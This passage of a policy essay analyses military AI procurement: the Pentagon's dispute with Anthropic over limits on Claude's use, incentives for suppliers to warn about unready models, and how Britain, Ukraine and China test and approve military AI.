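The Pentagon's main argument would hold even if Anthropic were right about reliability. In a brief supporting the government, summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president. The think tank also argued that a vendor able to withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it means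 no harm.

As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for a company's permission, which few armed forces would accept.

Anthropic, as the supplier, probably knows best how much the chance of failure would fall with more testing. The Pentagon knows more about the harm delay would do, because it has the intelligence on the enemy and knows what its forces could use instead. So Anthropic was poorly placed to decide whether the armed forces should wait. But the Pentagon could not decide well without good information about how often Claude fails, so it needed to hear Anthropic's warning first, even if it had every right to overrule it.

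Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. Anthropic's exclusion of these two uses might therefore have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But "human involvement" is vague. A drone that an operator launches, and that picks its own target after losing its radio link, might count as having human involvement and still break Anthropic's terms.

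The two sides also agreed more about the technology than their argument suggests. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is close to Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is therefore a reason to test every supplier's model rather than to prefer suppliers that have not mentioned it.

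### Does punishing refusal teach suppliers to keep quiet?

Suppose the Pentagon thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is unready for some use. A supplier warns the Pentagon 80 per cent of the time when its model is unready, and 20 per cent of the time when the model is ready, perhaps because the supplier dislikes the use. Fear of punishment then makes suppliers warn less often.

| Illustrative case | Unready supplier warns | Ready supplier warns | Chance the model is unready after a warning | Chance the model is unready after silence |
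|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of punishment | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Fear deters both equally | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Fear mostly deters suppliers with ready models | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The last row is the strongest argument for punishing suppliers that say their AI is not ready. If punishment mainly discourages companies that use reliability as a cover for their politics, the remaining warnings are more believable. But in both cases with punishment, the buyer can learn almost nothing from a supplier's silence, and most suppliers will be silent.

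The effect of adding suppliers depends on how the buyer responds to a warning. Suppose eight suppliers have similar unready models and each independently decides whether to warn the buyer. If each warns 80 per cent of the time, there is an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁸) that at least one stays silent, so a buyer that switches suppliers after a warning will usually find one willing to sell. If each warns only 20 per cent of the time, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one warns, compared with 20 per cent with a single supplier. A buyer that tests all eight models after a single warning is therefore much safer with eight suppliers than with one.

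Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised such concerns suggests that he saw their silence as a point in their favour. Scientific American reported that a senior official had also told Axios the government would make Anthropic "pay a price". Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A rival that saw a 10 per cent chance of losing $2 billion would face an expected loss of $200 million, as much as the whole Pentagon agreement was worth.

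There is some evidence of fear among suppliers, but little about whether they have changed their behaviour. In briefs to the California court, 38 employees of AI companies wrote that the measures would discourage professional debate, and trade associations described members who feared similar treatment. Both groups have an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers. The government replied that Anthropic had continued to speak freely and that its valuation had risen. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures. A rival might still conclude that a public refusal is good for business.

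To test whether fear makes suppliers warn the Pentagon less, investigators could compare what suppliers tell it about a model with what they tell civilian customers about the same model. If warnings to the Pentagon became rarer or vaguer while those to hospitals and banks did not, fear would be a likely explanation. A drop in the number of warnings after February 2026 wouldn't be enough evidence, because newer models may have fewer faults. Investigators could also check, after each serious failure, whether the supplier had predicted it in its own records. Congress or GAO could ask for the warnings and the internal records, but outsiders can't see either.

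The two rulings imply different lessons for a supplier. If the appeals court is right that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, a company can warn freely provided it then signs. If Lin is right that the Pentagon was punishing public criticism, private warnings may be safe but public ones are not, and Congress and voters would be the last to hear of a problem.

### Passing on a warning without a veto

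Anthropic combined a warning with a refusal, but a supplier could give a warning and still agree to all lawful uses. The Pentagon could require a written statement of known limits with every new version of a model. For each intended use, the supplier would describe the conditions in which the model tends to fail, estimate how often it fails, and attach the evidence.

A supplier's warning that its AI is not ready should go to the operational test office as well as the programme office, because the programme office may prefer to ignore it. For example, if a supplier warns that its model misidentifies at least 5 per cent of vehicles at night, testers can reject that claim with 95 per cent confidence after 59 representative night trials without an error. If the trials do produce errors, the Pentagon learns about them before the system is used in battle.

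A named senior official could then overrule the warning by signing a short explanation, with a copy to the defence committees in Congress. Nobody would have to call the company, and in an emergency the official could sign within minutes. Signing would also make it harder for her to escape blame if the system malfunctioned, without increasing the blame she would face for a delay.

Suppliers might list every fault they can imagine to avoid blame. The *Boyle* ruling already encourages them to report the dangers they know of. To discourage padding, the Pentagon could ask suppliers to rank the most serious faults and estimate their rates, then compare those estimates with later test results. If a company's warnings were usually accurate, its next warning would get more attention.

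Suppliers also need some protection. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the appeal ruling may let the government use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants, even if they mean no harm. Congress could forbid the Pentagon to treat an honest written warning as a supply-chain risk, while leaving it free to end the contract. Congress has shown some interest in what suppliers know. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers, though incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

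Some suppliers will still refuse to sell for a particular use, as Anthropic did, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Before the supplier leaves, the Pentagon should ask for its statement of limits. If Claude is too unreliable to control a weapon, the models that replace it may have similar faults, and the Pentagon could use the statement to decide where to start testing them.

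## Do other countries handle the pressure differently?

Britain, Ukraine and China all want military AI quickly, and each faces the same problem of hidden information as the Pentagon. They differ in who can declare a system ready and in what happens when it fails.

| | Britain | Ukraine | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares a system ready? | Officials, whose seniority depends on a risk rating | A state marketplace lists the product and a front-line unit decides whether to use it | Military equipment authorities, by criteria they do not publish |
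| Who tests it? | The supplier and the defence ministry | The supplier, with state help, and then the unit in combat | Suppliers and military testers, who rarely publish results |
| How fast do complaints reach the supplier? | Weeks at best, for drones | Often days | Unknown, and there is no current war to produce them |
| Who pays for failure? | It depends on the contract | The unit loses money and perhaps lives, and the supplier loses orders | Often the state on both sides, because it owns many suppliers |

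### Britain's faster procurement

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Integrated Procurement Model* (2024) set a maximum of five years for delivering equipment and three for digital programmes, but allowed longer for the most complex projects. By default, the ministry uses "spiral development", fielding a "minimum deployable capability" quickly and improving it in later versions. James Cartlidge said in the *Defence Procurement Minister oral statement on the Integrated Procurement Model* (2024) that such programmes would aim for 60 to 80 per cent of what was possible. Minimum deployable capability would replace two older milestones, initial and full operating capability.

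Like Hegseth's "85% solution", this could mean a drone that has fewer functions or one that makes more mistakes. Spiral development also removes the date on which somebody has to declare the whole system finished. If money for the second version never arrives, soldiers may have to keep using the first, with its faults. The ministry anticipated this problem and promised to change its financial process to allow for upgrades.

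The model includes some protection against haste. Independent experts are supposed to challenge a major programme's assumptions before it starts, and staff should feel "safe to challenge" the status quo and report risks early. RAND's *Pace Through Integration?* (2024) noted that, on paper, the model contains many approaches RAND had identified over the years.

Britain's Ministry of Defence said it had learned from Ajax, an armoured vehicle whose noise and vibration harmed soldiers during trials. By the end of 2021 the ministry had paid about £3.2 billion and received 26 of the 589 vehicles it had ordered, according to the National Audit Office. It withheld payments for more than two years. In November 2025 a minister declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability. Later that month about 30 soldiers fell ill after using it on an exercise, and the Army paused its use. These faults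 did not involve AI and were much easier to notice than a targeting model's rare errors. Yet even after years of trials and withheld payments, the declaration that the vehicle was ready was unreliable.

Britain went further in April 2026, when its defence ministry opened a three-month route to a contract for software, AI and off-the-shelf products, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a study published that September by the think tank CSIS. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. The ministry can use the time it saves for testing, so a quicker contract does not have to mean a quicker deployment. Whether the ministry uses the time this way depends mostly on its rules for AI.

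### The rules on dependable AI

Those rules are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They cover much more than weapons. Software that recognises objects in surveillance images or suggests plans to a commander also needs a risk rating. The American Directive 3000.09 requires no senior review of such software if a person makes the final choice of target.

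| Risk rating | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The command or organisation responsible for the project |

The rating is based on the risk that remains if all the planned safeguards work as intended. Suppose software misidentifies 50 vehicles in 1,000, and the project team expects operators to catch 90 per cent of the errors. Five vehicles would remain misidentified, and the team might rate the risk as moderate. If operators actually catch 20 per cent, 40 remain misidentified. An optimistic assumption about operators could therefore keep the decision away from senior officials.

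The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe a toolkit whose users, who seem to be the project teams themselves, first assess the risks, benefits and safeguards. They should consult experts if a risk scores medium or higher. A team in a hurry can avoid that step by scoring its risks as low, and may do so without being dishonest.

The directive requires a separate team to verify a model, using data kept apart from its training data. Tests must include conditions at the edge of the system's intended use, and the system must behave safely outside that range. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new. If nobody can obtain enough assurance about a system, the ministry must not adopt AI for that purpose. Officials must also withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably in service.

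However, the ministry lets teams adapt a requirement they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. The directive's cover note calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a later handbook that supplies some of these tools, including templates for recording a model's limitations and routes for escalating problems. The handbook's legal and ethical section was still in development when Whittaker wrote.

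Under the directive, staff "must" make suppliers demonstrate their competence, but contracts only "should consider" access to data and algorithms. Each major part of the ministry must also give the second permanent secretary an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. Parliament receives its assurance through ministers, whereas the American operational test office sends its findings to Congress. A British minister who wants a system quickly therefore has more control than an American counterpart over what legislators learn about it.

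### Can the ministry judge what it buys?

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's rhetoric on AI and reality. It urged the ministry to become more comfortable with risk and rapid development, and criticised JSP 936 for hardly mentioning pace. One witness, Simona Soare of Lancaster University, said officials try to avoid purchases they might regret but overlook the military capability lost through excessive caution.

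This is close to the American reformers' argument, and the evidence has a similar limitation. Anduril, Palantir and other suppliers gave evidence, but the committee did not invite any on the safe and accountable use of AI weapons, because a House of Lords committee had already examined it. Its report is much better evidence about the harm from delay than from haste.

CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies catastrophic risks, had given the Defence Committee the opposite warning several years earlier. It feared that the ministry would buy and deploy AI prematurely, partly because its staff might lack the skills to judge whether a system was ready. It wanted senior officials to have clear responsibility, so that they would have a reason to prevent procurement errors.

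A shortage of expertise can cause both problems, because an official who can't tell a good model from a bad one may reject the good one or accept the bad one. According to CSIS, the Defence Committee found that AI expertise played a limited role in buying decisions and that the AI workforce was too small. The committee also noted that the head of the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's main centre for AI knowledge, was a one-star officer with limited influence over adoption elsewhere.

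CSIS makes six proposals for turning the ministry into what JSP 936 calls an "intelligent customer":

1. Give all procurement staff basic training in AI, with specialist training for those who manage riskier projects.
2. Develop a common vocabulary for comparing AI systems, including how much authority each one receives.
3. Make the AI Model Arena permanent. This pilot platform tests models in realistic and hostile conditions.
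4. Write standard contract terms on data, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and what happens if a supplier leaves.
5. Require and fund checks throughout a system's life.
6. Build a market of independent firms that can test AI for the ministry.

The fourth proposal addresses the risk that a start-up supplier will fail. Soare told the Defence Committee that fewer than one in five British AI start-ups last four years, and a warranty from a bankrupt company is worth little. CSIS suggests that a neutral third party should hold copies of the training data and model, so that another company could maintain the system. This would make it easier for the ministry to reject an update or change supplier, though it would not recover the money spent on a bad product.

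The fifth would also settle in advance which changes need a full new assessment. Retraining a model on new data for the same job might need only a faster check, but using it in a new environment would need the full assessment. Contracts would require a decision about retraining when specified signs of trouble appear, such as declining accuracy or incident reports from operators, and would name the official responsible for that decision. Even the faster check would need trials the supplier had not seen.

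Independent assessors would be useful only if the programme office could not pick a lenient one. CSIS recommends that the Defence AI Centre specify the assessors' work, which should help. But its recommendations rest mainly on an analysis of existing policies, and it offers no evidence that ministries with such contracts receive more reliable AI.

### Ukrainian units as customers

Ukraine used cheap drones to make up for its shortage of tanks and artillery. Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so some Ukrainian drones can carry out part of an attack by themselves. According to Goussac and Boulanin, Ukraine first relied on imports and donations, then increasingly on its own manufacturers, which still use mostly foreign components.

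Brave1, a Ukrainian state initiative that began in April 2023, connects soldiers with developers and investors and helps them test new equipment. Military units can buy directly from its online marketplace, which lists more than 1,000 products, from autonomous drones to intelligence software. Units can also earn points for strikes they record on video and spend the points on equipment. Central agencies still buy many of Ukraine's weapons.

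The marketplace removes several links from the chain of delegation. An American soldier with a faulty drone may have to complain through a service, a programme office and a main contractor before the complaint reaches the company that wrote the software. A Ukrainian unit can complain to the manufacturer or buy from another one. A repeat order is also fairly good evidence that a unit is satisfied with a drone, because the unit will suffer much of the harm if the drone fails.

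Frequent use reveals common faults quickly. If a unit makes 20 drone flights a day and the software fails on 5 per cent of flights, the unit has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure within three days. A supplier cannot hide such a fault for long after the sale, and it has a strong reason to fix it before the next order.

James Black of RAND Europe told the Defence Committee that the threat to Ukraine's existence had encouraged more experimentation. The committee noted that much of Ukraine's AI still has a limited or supporting role. Ukraine's success with ordinary remote-controlled drones is therefore only partial evidence that the same experimental approach works for AI.

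### What quick feedback misses

If the software has a dangerous fault that appears once in 10,000 flights, a single unit making 20 flights a day would need about four years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If 100 such units combined their records, they would need about 15 days. A decentralised system therefore still needs a central office to collect reports and recognise when isolated accidents have the same cause.

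A crew may not know why a drone failed, either. If it disappears behind enemy lines, the cause could be jamming, gunfire or the software. A unit might blame the enemy for a fault the manufacturer could have fixed, or the manufacturer for Russian jamming. Reports are much more useful if the drone sends back a record of its decisions while it still has a connection.

The soldiers who rate equipment also see only some of its effects. They will usually notice if a drone misses a tank, but may never learn that it hit a house full of civilians, and civilians have no part in the ratings. The points scheme makes this worse by rewarding recorded hits, which are easier to count than mistakes that a careful system avoided. Ukraine does have a reason to be careful that an army fighting abroad may lack, since much of the war takes place among its own citizens.

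Products on Brave1 reportedly undergo a legal and ethical review before they can receive funding or go on sale. The review is supposed to check that they comply with Ukrainian law, the laws of war and NATO-compatible standards. Few details are public, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers test a drone's ability to distinguish civilians or mainly read the manufacturer's documents. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose regulation of AI in defence, because it wants innovation to continue without such constraints.

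An essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that published Goussac and Boulanin's report, warns that letting units buy AI for themselves may bypass officials who could recognise a supplier's exaggerations. Front-line soldiers know whether a drone hit its target, but they may not know what data its developers used or whether an enemy could take control of it. Ukrainian officials have also acknowledged that rapid buying for the front can complicate long-term planning.

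### Suppliers and corruption in China

Large state-owned groups dominate China's traditional arms industry, but AI has brought in many private companies. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI-related military contracts from 2020. It found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. SIPRI links such purchases to "military–civil fusion", China's strategy for moving civilian technology into military use, which involves experimenting with new AI.

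Ownership affects who pays for a failure. If a state-owned company compensates the armed forces for a faulty system, the government is partly paying itself. The threat to the company's managers' careers may be a stronger incentive, but only if their superiors find out about the fault. A private supplier can lose its own money, although it may hesitate to admit a problem to a customer with so much power over its business.

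Corruption investigations suggest that Chinese leaders do not always trust what they are told about military equipment. In July 2023 the military's Equipment Development Department asked the public to report procurement irregularities dating back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who led the department from 2017 to 2022, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023. The Communist Party expelled him the following year for giving and taking bribes, and said he had seriously damaged the military equipment sector.

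Bribery can make additional testing worthless. Suppose finishing a system would cost a supplier 20, but an inspector will pass it unfinished for a bribe of 5. The supplier gains 15 by paying the bribe, however difficult the official test is. If investigators have a 5 per cent chance of catching the bribe, the punishment must cost the supplier at least 300 to remove that gain. Severe punishments may help, but they could also make honest officials afraid to approve anything.

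China's public corruption cases do not show that a bribe put an unready AI system into service. Official announcements seldom identify the equipment, and the Communist Party may publicise some cases for political reasons. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence believed corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Outsiders cannot inspect the missiles, and even if the report is right, it is weak evidence of how China tests software.

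### Doubts within the Chinese armed forces

Some Chinese officers and defence researchers have written openly about the weaknesses of military AI. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of their journal articles in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), another study from the Georgetown centre. The writers worried about scarce military data, systems that people could not understand or trust, and inadequate testing. They also discussed the danger that AI could escalate a crisis.

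These articles are good evidence that specialists know about the problem, but weaker evidence about what commanders do. Researchers may emphasise a danger to get funding to solve it, and military journals do not publish everything their authors know. An officer who writes about unreliable AI in general may also be unable to stop a particular programme.

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces must rely heavily on exercises to find faults. It also has no independent auditor that publishes assessments of its weapons as GAO does. Purchase notices can show what the military wants and who won a contract, but not how often the product failed or who accepted it. Public evidence therefore cannot establish whether China fields AI too early more often than the United States does.

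### What could a peacetime buyer copy?

An army at peace could give its units small budgets to choose cheap drones that central testers had already checked for security and basic safety. It would learn a lot about poor batteries and confusing controls, but less about how the drones performed against a real enemy. It could learn some of this by having a team try to jam and deceive the drones during exercises.

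A peacetime ministry would still learn more slowly than Ukraine. A brigade that flies 20 drones a day for ten days a year makes 200 flights. If all succeed, and the flights are independent and realistic, it can rule out failure rates above about 1.5 per cent. Under the same conditions, ten brigades that share their records could rule out rates above about 0.15 per cent. Sharing records matters more than letting brigades choose what they buy, and a ministry could start doing it without changing how it buys.

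Britain already uses knowledge of components and software from its partnership with Ukraine when it develops uncrewed systems. That knowledge is valuable, but a drone that works in Ukraine may still fail in the Arctic. Britain also has much less reason than Ukraine to accept unreliable equipment, because a British unit at home loses far less by waiting.

Britain's risk ratings could work almost anywhere. In the United States, they would bring senior attention to targeting software that Directive 3000.09 allows without it. Any country adopting the ratings should add a requirement that someone outside the project check the assumptions about safeguards before the rating determines who must approve the system. The contract terms CSIS proposes do not depend on Britain's political system either, though a small ministry may lack the bargaining power to get them from a large AI laboratory.

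China's methods offer less to copy. Its government can put more pressure on private companies to cooperate than a democratic government normally can, but a company that cannot safely refuse an order may be reluctant to report a fault. Heavy punishment for bribery can support honest testing in any country if investigators are independent enough to pursue powerful officials. In China, investigators answer to the same party leadership that controls the armed forces and owns many of the suppliers.
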